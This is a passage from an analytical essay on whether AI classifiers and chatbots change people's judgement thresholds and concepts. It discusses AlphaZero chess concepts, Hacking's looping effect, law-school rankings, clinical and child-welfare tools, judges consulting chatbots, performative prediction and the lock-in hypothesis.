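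Lyu and colleagues describe both effects, in signal detection terms, as shifts in the decision criterion, or threshold. This suggests that "prevalence-induced concept change" is a misleading name, at least for the dots, which vary along a single scale from blue to purple. Participants could have kept the same concept of blue and changed their threshold for calling a dot blue. The unethical requests are a better candidate for a changed concept, because a request can be unethical in several ways, but a lower threshold would explain that result too. I would classify all three results as changed thresholds.

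Prevalence also complicates the radiology experiments. Half of the mammograms in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study showed cancer, whereas in ordinary screening fewer than one woman in a hundred has it. Radiologists in such a study may use different thresholds than they do at work, with or without AI.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The clearest attempt to teach people a machine's concepts comes from chess, where the machine's concepts were probably better than theirs. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess without human examples and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

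When AlphaZero considers a position, its neural network represents the board as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, which they write as a vector v. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences that it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ is the network's representation of a position in the preferred sequence and z⁻ the representation at the same step in a rejected one, they looked for a v such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. Many vectors satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero and leave out irrelevant information. (For ideas that consist in avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.)

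Most of the resulting vectors were useless, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept. They kept a concept only if the weaker version lacked it and could learn it well enough to apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Then they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each remaining vector better than patterns from human games could, and discarded the 27.1 per cent that failed this test.

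One of the surviving concepts is to provoke a small weakness long before exploiting it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move exposed Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost.

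Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. He attempted four puzzles for each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then, without help, tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told him what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Together, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one only went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

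The study had no comparison group of grandmasters, so some of the improvement may have a simpler cause. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, but they doubt that this explains much, because players at this level search for strange moves all the time. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have tested this. The researchers made that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from positions that illustrated a concept.

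Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to showing a changed concept. The grandmasters had to recognise an idea in positions they had never seen, and simply being more willing to play one kind of move would not have been enough. They also explained their thinking, and one described an AlphaZero plan as useful but "not natural". But Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of useful knowledge, which is broader than a way of sorting cases under a word. The grandmasters also gained ideas and, as far as we know, did not lose any.

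Even if the grandmasters had given up an old principle, it would not have been hijacking, because they studied AlphaZero's solutions deliberately and had excellent evidence that it played better than they did. A grandmaster can also try a new idea in a game and find out within hours whether it works, whereas a moderator who lets through a veiled threat that mentions where a woman's daughter goes to school may never learn what happened to the woman.

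## Studies of institutions that classify

Experiments can show how an hour or so with a classifier affects people. Institutions have long sorted people into diagnoses, grades and ranks, and philosophers and sociologists were studying the effects well before people could use chatbots to judge applicants. These studies usually lack a control group, so it is hard to say what caused a change. But they describe people who use a category every working day and have something to lose by ignoring it.

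### The looping effect

People often find out how experts have classified them, and some change as a result, whereas an electron behaves the same way whatever physicists call it. When people change, what the experts knew about them stops being true, and the experts have to revise the classification. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the "looping effect" in *Making Up People*, published in the London Review of Books.

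Hacking's main example is multiple personality. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in unhappy people, who at first showed the symptoms their doctors expected, with two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists now counted this among the standard symptoms, and therapists drew out more personalities as part of the treatment. Training weekends and television talk shows spread the idea that sexual abuse in childhood was the cause, and patients then recovered memories of abuse. Citing Hacking's earlier work, *Making Up a Mimic* (Fellows, 2023) adds that after a film about a patient called Eve, who had three personalities, most newly diagnosed patients also had three. The average jumped to 16 after a book and a film about Sybil, who had 16.

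Hacking argues that by 1985 being a "multiple" had become a way to live and to understand oneself, which it had not been in 1955. He doesn't claim that these patients were pretending. He makes the same argument about high-functioning autism, though he thinks it would be absurd to add that no such people existed before. A survey in Camberwell, in London, found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, while American surveys in 2006 found 57. Hacking notes that people dispute whether autism has become more common or doctors have widened the definition and look harder for cases. As in the moderator's case, we can't tell from a rising count alone which of these has happened.

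Looping starts with the people a category is applied to, while hijacking affects the people who apply it. Looping can also make a doubtful category more accurate. A psychiatrist in 1985 who said that a new patient had several personalities may well have been describing how the patient really lived, partly because other psychiatrists had made that way of living available. But if Hacking's history is right, many psychiatrists who used the category also changed their concept of the disorder, and that change spread much further than anything in the experiments. It is less clear whether this was hijacking, because those who believed in the diagnosis had arguments for it and many of their colleagues never accepted it. Hacking mentions, for example, a doctor in Ontario who, when a patient announces that she has multiple personality, asks for her health insurance card and says that the person in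 the photograph is the only one under treatment.

Administrative offices can produce a loop, just as clinics can. Prosperous countries identify young schoolchildren with developmental problems and assign them to special services. Officials need criteria for this, and Hacking points out that those criteria then help define what it is to be autistic. He regards this as mostly benign. A classifier's category could spread in the same way even if no one found it convincing, because once a label determines who gets help, parents and teachers have a reason to describe children in its terms.

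The people in a category sometimes take it over. In Hacking's best-known example, doctors controlled the category of homosexuality from the late nineteenth century until gay liberation. Fellows worries that AI will slow this kind of change. People now treat chatbots as therapists, teachers and friends, and accept labels from them, but a patient who protests against a label can change a human therapist's mind in a way that they cannot change a chatbot. This is truer of one conversation than of the whole industry, because companies retrain their models and critics can put pressure on the companies, as ImageNet's critics did. People can also avoid a category without reforming it, as when users who expect a platform to suppress posts about suicide write "unalive" instead. Fellows describes the results of living with such systems as largely unknown.

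### Law-school rankings

*U.S. News & World Report*, an outside publication, has ranked American law schools annually since 1990. For most of that time, about 40 per cent of a school's score came from surveys in which academics, lawyers and judges rated schools' reputations. Another 25 per cent measured how selective the school was, mainly through its students' grades and their scores on the LSAT, the admissions test. The rest came from graduates' employment and the school's resources.

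Espeland and Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, studied how the ranking had affected the schools. They interviewed administrators, professors and prospective students, and had completed more than 200 interviews by the time of their 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*. One effect they found was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Few academics know much about most of the country's nearly 200 law schools, so when a survey asks them to rate one, they may rely on its last rank, and their ratings then help determine its next one. The ranking also reduced very different qualities to one number, a process Espeland and Sauder call commensuration. It put a school that trains working adults at night on the same scale as one that trains future professors, and qualities missing from the formula were overlooked.

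In response, schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Careers offices spent more time tracking down graduates to ask whether they had jobs, and less time advising students. Some schools steered applicants with low scores into part-time courses, whose students were not counted in the ranking formula at the time. *Rating the Rankings* (Contexts, 2009), a short article on the same research, says that the ranking had created an "authoritative, public definition of school status". A school could rise only if another fell, so schools had reason to spend heavily on the figures used to rank them, whether or not anyone's education improved.

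The formula could affect judgements about individual applicants because it used the median test score of a school's new students. In a class of five with scores of 155, 158, 160, 165 and 170, the median is 160. Replacing the student who scored 158 with one who scored 162 raises the median to 162, but replacing her with one who scored 159, or even 140, leaves it at 160. An admissions officer who thinks only of the ranking should therefore care a great deal whether an applicant scored above or below 160, but not how far below. It is hard to think of a view of what makes a good lawyer that would draw the line there. Administrators told Espeland and Sauder that they had become less willing to take a chance on promising applicants with low scores.

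Decisions like these can change while the concept behind them stays the same. A dean may think the formula is silly but follow it because she could lose her job if her school fell ten places. She is like the moderator who clicks "agree" on her employer's orders, and many of the administrators in the study likewise complied with a ranking they criticised. But Sauder and Espeland, in *The discipline of rankings*, argue that the ranking also changed how people saw legal education. They draw on Michel Foucault, who described how constant surveillance teaches people to police themselves. They say people internalised the ranking because it made them anxious and because they were drawn to trying to manipulate it. Even resisting the ranking helped people internalise it, presumably because it kept them thinking about the number.

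The people who filled in the reputation surveys are the most likely to have had their judgement hijacked. A professor who has her own idea of what makes a law school good, but lets last year's rank override it when she rates a school, has changed her judgement, probably without checking whether the magazine's formula is a better guide. There is evidence that the schools changed their decisions and possibly their threshold for admission. Sauder and Espeland make the stronger claim that perceptions changed too, based mostly on what people said about themselves and remembered of earlier years. Tuition and the market for lawyers were also changing, and there were no similar unranked law schools for comparison.

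Later events suggest that the older concepts survived, at least in some places. In November 2022, Yale Law School, which had come first every year, announced that it would stop taking part. It complained that the ranking penalised schools for supporting students who went into public-interest work. Harvard and a number of others also withdrew. After three decades of rankings, people at the top schools could still say what the list left out, though this is easier for schools in that position. *U.S. News* kept ranking these schools from public data, but in response it gave less weight to reputation and test scores and more to employment and bar exam results.

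### Doctors who question the ground truth

An AI tool at work classifies each case, whereas nobody at Yale had to accept the magazine's verdict on a particular applicant. Classifying each case makes deference easier, but it also gives experts many more chances to notice when the tool is wrong.

Developers call the labels they use to train and test a program the "ground truth". The term makes the labels sound more reliable than they often are. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf studied managers at a major American hospital who were evaluating five AI tools. The study lasted 11 months, according to their article for business readers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*. All five tools had impressive accuracy figures, based on labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them out.

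The managers looked for an explanation and found that the experts' labels were quite uncertain. A doctor who looks at an image and writes down a diagnosis records what Lebovitz and colleagues call "know-what". In everyday work, doctors handle doubtful cases through "know-how", which might include comparing earlier scans, reading the patient's history or asking a colleague. The tools had learned only from the labels. A tool could therefore match the labels very well and still do worse than the doctors who supplied them when those doctors worked with real patients.

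The tools' failures prompted the managers to think harder about how their own experts reach a diagnosis, which is nearly the opposite of hijacking. But this is not strong evidence that hijacking is rare, because the managers were deciding whether to adopt the tools, so finding fault was part of their job. A radiologist with forty scans to read by the end of the day, using a tool the hospital has already bought, may have less time and less reason to look for faults.

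In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three hospital departments that used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in two of the departments did not use the AI's results in their final judgements. Those in the third regularly did, after working out ways to relate the results to their own knowledge.

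The radiologists in the third department sometimes changed their judgements, but they examined the tool's claims before accepting them, so the fourth condition for hijacking was not met. Those in the other two departments never deferred to the tool. Refusing to defer protects a doctor's concepts, but if the tool is good, a radiologist who ignores its correct warnings will miss cancers she could have found.

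### Child-welfare screeners

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, tested whether workers can tell when a tool is wrong. They studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of suspected child abuse and neglect need an investigation. In 2016 the county began showing screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, which a program calculated from official records about the family. The program was trained to predict later events such as a child's removal from home. Removal is a proxy label for danger, since it depends on what officials do as well as what parents do.

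Screeners changed their decisions once they had the score. But a technical glitch made the tool miscalculate some scores, and the researchers could later work out the correct ones. Screeners were evidently still thinking about each family for themselves, because they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

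This is good evidence against the idea that people simply accept whatever number is on the screen. It is weaker evidence against hijacking, because the scores were wrong by the tool's own standard. A screener who had fully adopted the tool's category, and thought of a child in danger as one whose family has a long official record, would still be puzzled by a low score for such a family. She might even spot the glitch sooner than a colleague who listened mainly to the caller. A test for hijacking would need cases where the tool worked as designed and was still wrong, such as a wealthy family in serious trouble that had never used public services. The screeners' behaviour shows that their judgements changed, but it does not show whether their threshold or concept changed.

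*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses richer material, verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing their cases. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to extreme ones. Middling scores give them little to defer to, so this habit leaves most cases to human judgement. It also means that the tool has most influence when it looks most certain, whether or not it is right. Transcripts are a promising way to look for changed concepts because they contain reasons as well as decisions. If caseworkers used to talk about whether a child was eating properly, and a few years later talked about how many earlier reports the family had, that would suggest a change in what they meant by "at risk".

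### Colonoscopies after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) came close to measuring how well people work once a tool is gone, which neither child-welfare study did. Late in 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. From then on, doctors used the system for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

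The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4 per cent). If the earlier rate had continued, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

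But a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. The later patients may have been healthier in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture, or the doctors may have been busier. A comparison group of similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped, because a fall there too would have pointed to another cause. The study also covers only the first three months, so we don't know whether the doctors would have got worse, recovered, or stayed at the lower rate.

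Even if AI was responsible, these doctors may not have changed their concept of an adenoma. A pathologist usually classifies a polyp only after a doctor has seen and removed it, so a missed adenoma is normally a growth the doctor never noticed. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms, so it can't distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a higher threshold. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to decision support become less focused and less motivated when they work alone. Vicente and Matute considered the same explanation, a lapse of attention, for their participants. It would mean that the doctors lost a skill rather than adopted the AI's concept of an adenoma.

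### A school district, a tax agency and some judges

Each of these tools had one narrow task, but public bodies also use software to interpret words whose meaning people dispute. We know a fair amount about what officials did in three American cases, but less about what anyone came to believe.

The Mason City school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to look for "sex acts" in books. *Popular Science* reported in August 2023 that staff compiled a list of often-challenged books, kept those with complaints about sexual content, and asked ChatGPT whether each one described or depicted a sex act. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a broader procedure, in which the district screened its entire catalogue. The district removed 19 books, including *Beloved* and *The Handmaid's Tale*. When *Popular Science* asked ChatGPT a similar question about the same 19, it identified only four as containing explicit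 or sexual content. The two questions were worded differently, and the size of the gap suggests that the result depended heavily on the phrasing.

The official in charge, Bridgette Exman, said it was not feasible to read every book in the time available. She then wrote a *New York Times* essay headlined "This Summer, I Became the Book-Banning Monster of Iowa". She does not seem to have adopted ChatGPT's classification of the books as her own view. She also could not use her own concept of a "sex act", because the district had to apply the definition in Iowa law. In this case, an institution under legal pressure handed a decision to a program, but there is no evidence that anybody's threshold or concept changed.

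The US Internal Revenue Service offers an online Interactive Tax Assistant. It is a question tree rather than a language model, and each answer determines the next question until the program reaches a conclusion, such as that the user can deduct an expense. *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), by the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, examines the assistant. It uses the term "simplexity" for an agency's practice of presenting complicated law as if it were simple, without admitting that it has left anything out. For example, a user who took a trip partly for work and partly for pleasure might have to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the trip was for business. A lawyer might think the case was arguable, but the tree has no branch for that. If the assistant's conclusion is wrong, the taxpayer generally cannot hold the agency to it.

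Most users consult the assistant because they don't know what the law means by a word such as "dependent", so if they come away with an oversimplified idea, it hasn't displaced a better one. A better example of hijacking would be an accountant who knew of an exception but stopped applying it because the assistant left it out. Blank and Osofsky's evidence concerns the guidance itself, so it doesn't show that this has happened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that governments are now trying out language models for tailored legal guidance. A taxpayer could at least explain the mixed trip to a language model, though it might give an equally simple answer.

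Judges are easier to study because they publish their reasons. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a federal appeals court considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful, and the photographs did not look like landscaping to him. He asked ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, and both answered that the installation could be landscaping. The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom wrote a separate opinion suggesting that judges might use language models, alongside dictionaries, as evidence of ordinary meaning. A few months later, *United States v. Deleon* raised the question of whether a robber who held a cashier at gunpoint had "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked three models about the phrase ten times each, and reported that the answers varied somewhat in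 wording but shared the same core meaning.

In *Ross v. United States* (February 2025), the District of Columbia's highest court considered whether prosecutors had proved animal cruelty against a woman who left her dog in a hot car. The dissenting judge consulted ChatGPT about whether the danger was common knowledge, and another judge wrote separately about how courts might use AI. In all three cases, the judge who used a chatbot did so in a concurring or dissenting opinion, which is not binding law.

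Newsom's trampoline opinion is the closest of these to hijacking. He had a concept of landscaping and a firm impression of the photographs, and two programs disagreed with him. But he described the disagreement publicly and discussed at length whether language models are good evidence of how people speak, so he did not defer to them unthinkingly, even if he changed his mind about trampolines. His opinion shows that his judgement came under pressure, but not that his concept of landscaping changed. A judge who consulted a chatbot privately and cited only the dictionary would be far more worrying and almost impossible to study.

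The models' categories may also be a poor guide to ordinary meaning. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama and colleagues asked language models questions about interpretation in several forms and compared the answers with people's. Changing a question's form could drastically change a model's conclusion, and the models' judgements correlated only weakly to moderately with human ones. Newsom's thirty queries repeated one question, so they could show how stable the answer was for that wording but not whether another wording would change it.

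### How much evidence a charge of injustice needs

Several philosophers have claimed that medical AI causes epistemic injustice, which Fricker defines as a wrong done to someone as a knower. A standard example is a doctor who disbelieves a patient because of a prejudice about the patient's social group. In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) argues that these claims often assume what they need to prove. He asks for evidence that an injustice has occurred and that it outweighs the system's benefits.

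Automation bias alone does not meet the first demand. A doctor who disbelieves a patient merely because a program's output contradicts her may be reasoning badly, but Hummel thinks this is not clearly epistemic injustice unless prejudice, or some other feature that theories of epistemic injustice require, is behind it. Discounting what someone says can also be correct. Hummel borrows an example from Morten Fibieger Byskov, in which passengers care very much how a pilot flies the plane, but most know too little to have a say in it. If a program predicted addiction far better than patients and doctors could, setting aside their predictions might not wrong anyone.

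Epistemic hijacking does not require prejudice, so some cases that Hummel would exclude could still count as hijacking. But his complaint also applies to claims of hijacking. Anyone who claims that a tool has hijacked a doctor's concept of addiction risk needs evidence for each of the four conditions, starting with how the doctor used to assess that risk.

Hummel accepts that one system, NarxCare, does cause epistemic injustice. This American program uses prescription records to score patients' risk from drugs such as opioid painkillers, and Hummel describes programs of this kind as practically mandatory for clinicians. Cochran and colleagues (2021) compared one of these risk measures with an established questionnaire about substance use. The patients whom the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor general health and severe pain. This looks like the problem with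 the hospital program that used cost as a measure of need. People in severe pain may fill many prescriptions simply to treat it, so a measure based on prescriptions may wrongly flag them for misuse.

This is good evidence of a defective category. But by his own standard, Hummel concludes too quickly that NarxCare commits an injustice. The validation study did not examine whether doctors believed the score over their patients, or whether prejudice played any part. A doctor who has to look at a score can still ignore it, as radiologists in two of the three hospital departments did.

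Hummel's distinction between constructing a medical problem and solving it is more useful for studying hijacking. Doctors construct a problem when they decide what counts as a disease, which outcomes matter and where to set a threshold. Only then can anyone ask whether a tool helps to solve it, and accuracy figures are relevant only to that question. A tool can also change how doctors construct the problem. In Hummel's example, a drug-monitoring program reduces prescriptions, and doctors start to treat fewer prescriptions as the goal. He thinks people can notice and reverse such shifts, but admits that the shifts can be subtle and that companies with an interest in the outcome may influence them.

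He also admits that a demand for evidence can be unjust. Patients with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, have symptoms that established tests do not pick up. A researcher who accepted only test results would exclude what those patients know. So a study of how NarxCare affects doctors should look beyond prescription counts. Researchers could ask doctors, before they start using the program and again a year later, what would make them think that a patient had a problem with opioids. If their answers shifted from the drug's effect on the patient's life to the number of pharmacies the patient had used, that would be better evidence of a changed concept than a fall in prescriptions.

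## Models and language data on change over time

Asking doctors twice, a year apart, what counts as an opioid problem might show that their concept had changed, but not where it would be after ten years and several new versions of the software. Researchers study such slow change with mathematical models, which show what follows from a set of assumptions, and with large collections of text, which record how people have used words.

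### A threshold that drifts

A simple model, with figures invented for illustration, tracks one moderator's threshold for flagging posts. She rates how menacing each post is from 0 to 100 and flags those that reach 50. The classifier's threshold on the same scale is 60, so it lets through some posts that she would flag. Each month, her threshold moves one-fifth of the remaining distance towards the classifier's. If the developers never retrain the classifier, her threshold rises to 52, then 53.6, then about 54.9, and keeps approaching 60.

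Now suppose the developers retrain the classifier every month on her latest decisions, but something in the procedure always puts its threshold 10 points above hers. Her threshold rises 2 points a month and reaches 70 after ten months, when the classifier's is 80.

In a third version, she also hears about cases independently of the classifier, such as when someone complains that she let through a post by their stalker. Each month, these cases pull her back by a quarter of her distance from 50. At 58 they pull her back 2 points, which cancels the classifier's pull, so the drift stops.

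| Month | Classifier stays at 60 | Classifier retrained to sit 10 above her | Retrained, with independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 53.6 | 54 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 56 | 54.6 |
| 10 | 58.9 | 70 | 57.5 |
| 20 | 59.9 | 90 | 58.0 |

In all three versions, next month's d is 2 + βd, where d is her distance from 50 and β is the share of that distance that carries over into the next month. β is 0.8 in the first version, 1 in the second and 0.75 in the third. When β is below 1, d settles at 2/(1 − β), which is 10 in the first version and 8 in the third. In the second version, d grows by 2 every month without settling.

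The drift is unlimited only because the gap stays at 10 points. If retraining copied her threshold accurately, the gap would close at once and she would stop moving. Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated the bias of the people it learned from, but only because their answers were noisy. The model also assumes that she always moves a fifth of the way, whereas many of Vicente and Matute's participants dropped the AI's rule or never adopted it, and it leaves out colleagues who might disagree. The independent cases help only if she hears about them and if 50 was a good threshold to begin with. If it wasn't, the drift might be an improvement. Because she has only one threshold on one scale, the model can't represent a changed concept, which would put the posts in a different order.

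### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists study a similar loop called "performative prediction", in which a prediction influences the thing it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They work out the consequences for a biased coin, but the same arithmetic applies to an invented bank. Suppose that 70 per cent of the applicants in a risky group would default if the bank treated everyone alike, and that every 10 points by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50 per cent adds 2 points to the default rate. The bank predicts 70 per cent, and 74 per cent default. It retrains its model on those results and predicts 74 per cent, and then 74.8 per cent default. With further retraining, the prediction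 and the default rate converge at 75 per cent. The model is then "performatively stable", meaning that retraining it on the data it has helped to produce would give the same model. Its prediction is exactly right, but the prediction itself causes 5 of the 75 points.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never count against the model. The same could happen with labels instead of defaults. If moderators' decisions move towards a classifier's and its developers retrain it on those decisions, the developers will find that the two agree closely.

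A stable model does not always have the smallest error. Suppose the safe group mirrors the risky one, with 30 per cent defaulting if the bank treats everyone alike. If the bank exaggerates and predicts 83 per cent for the risky group and 17 per cent for the safe one, about 77 and 23 per cent will default. Its predictions no longer match the default rates, but its mean squared error falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, because outcomes are easier to predict when their probabilities are further from 50 per cent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to learning. A company that judged its classifier only by its error would have reason to prefer one that pushed people towards predictable answers.

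Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model, specifically if ε < γ/L. ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best setting, and L measures how strongly the slope of that error depends on the data. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ. If the condition fails, retraining may never converge.

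The theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, no matter how long people have been using it. The moderator's case doesn't fit this assumption, because the same classifier moves her to 52 in the first month and 53.6 in the second. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) drop the assumption and let people's response depend on their current state as well as on the classifier. They find conditions under which retraining still converges to a classifier close to the best one.

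Predictions about people don't always have this kind of influence. As Grunberg and Modigliani pointed out in 1954, a private prediction cannot change events. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, is therefore too broad in saying that the influence occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

### What retraining recovers

Earlier results mostly covered models with a small influence on their data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies models with a large influence. In the basic version, people's average response to an item is αf* + βf. Here f is the model's current score for the item, and f* is a property of the item that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. The weights α and β set how much each counts. Retraining turns this response into the model's next score, which gives the drift rule again with a different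 constant. The score settles at αf*/(1 − β) if β lies between −1 and 1, and there is no stable point at β = 1. But Hardt proves that developers can make retraining converge even when the model's influence is far stronger than the item's, by penalising large scores or rescaling them after each round.

Hardt concludes that repeated retraining will settle on a video's quality even if its position on the page accounts for 90 per cent of a click and its quality for only 10 per cent. With this weighting (β = 0.9), an initial error takes 22 rounds of retraining to shrink to a tenth of its size.

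This result is more reassuring about concepts than about thresholds, because retraining preserves the ranking of the items but not their absolute scores. A classifier could rank every post correctly and still label far too few of them as threats.

Even the ranking is guaranteed to hold only if the model influences people about equally on every item. When its influence varies, Hardt shows that an item's score settles at s/(1 − β), where s is the part of the score that does not depend on the model and β is the strength of the model's influence on that item. Suppose a veiled threat has an s of 0.6, and moderators ignore the classifier on posts like this, so β is 0 and the score stays at 0.6. A violent joke has an s of only 0.3, but moderators defer heavily to the classifier on violent words, so β is 0.6. Under this formula, the joke's score settles at 0.75, so uneven deference is enough to rank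 it above the threat.

The stable signal can also be a bad one. Hardt's example is a video's quality, but viewers' lasting taste for sensational titles would be just as independent of the model, and retraining would converge on that instead.

The same mathematics can be used to forecast drift from three measurements. Dividing the second change by the first gives β. A moderator who goes from 50 to 52 to 53.6 has a β of 1.6/2, or 0.8, and is forecast to end up at 60. In practice, the forecast is sensitive to small differences in the readings. If the third reading had been 53.5, the forecast would have been 58. Hardt also shows that the method no longer isolates β if the model's influence changes from round to round, as it would if a moderator gradually came to trust the tool.

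### The lock-in hypothesis

These theories represent people's response as a formula. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) try to explain that response in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They argue that language models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back, and that people mistake the repetition for confirmation. They conclude that the population will eventually converge on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly shift.

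In one mathematical model, a group of people and an AI try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, each person makes a noisy measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate, while the AI combines the estimates that people report. Nobody accounts for the fact that the AI's estimate already includes their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

Whether this does any harm depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. If there are N − 1 people, the AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, then one trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone reaches the truth, but if it is above 1, they grow. At 1.1, the echo of a measurement is about 117 times as strong after fifty trips, so chance results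 from the first few rounds outweigh everything that people measure later, and the population becomes certain of a wrong answer.

Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, because with 100 people the weights need only exceed 0.1 in each direction. With 100 million people, almost any fixed amount of trust would meet it. They reply that people's trust in a source, per member of the group behind it, falls as the group grows, but the result then depends on how quickly that trust falls. If the AI averages people's reports, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves, which is a much stronger condition, although some people do.

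The model also describes beliefs rather than categories. The unknown number could be the right threshold for "threat", but the AI starts with no bias of its own and the final error comes from unlucky early measurements, whereas in epistemic hijacking the system's category is defective from the start.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in natural language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum on questions such as whether a declining population is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinion and broadcast a summary. After 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics had gathered near one end of the scale or the other.

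It is hard to say how much of this the feedback caused, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The simulated people were also all copies of one model, which may tend to agree with whatever it reads. Qiu and colleagues say they would like to see simulations in which people encounter evidence as well as the authority.

### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

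To study real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They extracted more than five million "concepts" from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips of the branches and general ones near the trunk. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the size of the smallest branch that held both. If most pairs fit on a small branch, people are writing about similar things. They focused mainly on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

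The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. If feedback matters, diversity should fall faster after the site switches to a model version trained on newer human data. The trend did turn downwards at all three switches for which there were data. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures also pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

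A new model version differs from the old one in style, abilities, training data and the requests it refuses, so a change that coincides with the switch between versions does not show that the model's learning from people caused it. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and say they are not yet certain why diversity drops.

More importantly for hijacking, a "concept" in this study is something people mention. Users who stop asking about religion and ask only about politics become less diverse by this measure, but they may still mean the same thing by "justice". The data therefore show a change in what people write about, not in their judgements, thresholds or concepts.

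### How a model's labels become ground truth

In the lock-in simulations, one language model played both the people and the authority, and another, GPT-4.1, scored how far each opinion had moved. Researchers now often use models to label data this way. If they publish the labels, other developers can train new systems on them and use the first model's guesses about categories as the standard for judging those systems.

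*Knowing Before Saying* (2025), a careful example, tests whether a language model's internal activity reveals, before the model has finished reasoning, if its answer will be correct. This requires labelling every answer as correct or incorrect. For the first model tested, GPT-4o mini labelled the training data and people labelled the test data, agreeing with GPT-4o mini on 91 to 95 per cent of a sample. For the second model, GPT-4o mini labelled all the data, so a high score means agreement with GPT-4o mini, including on answers it labelled wrongly, and the paper advises readers to be cautious.

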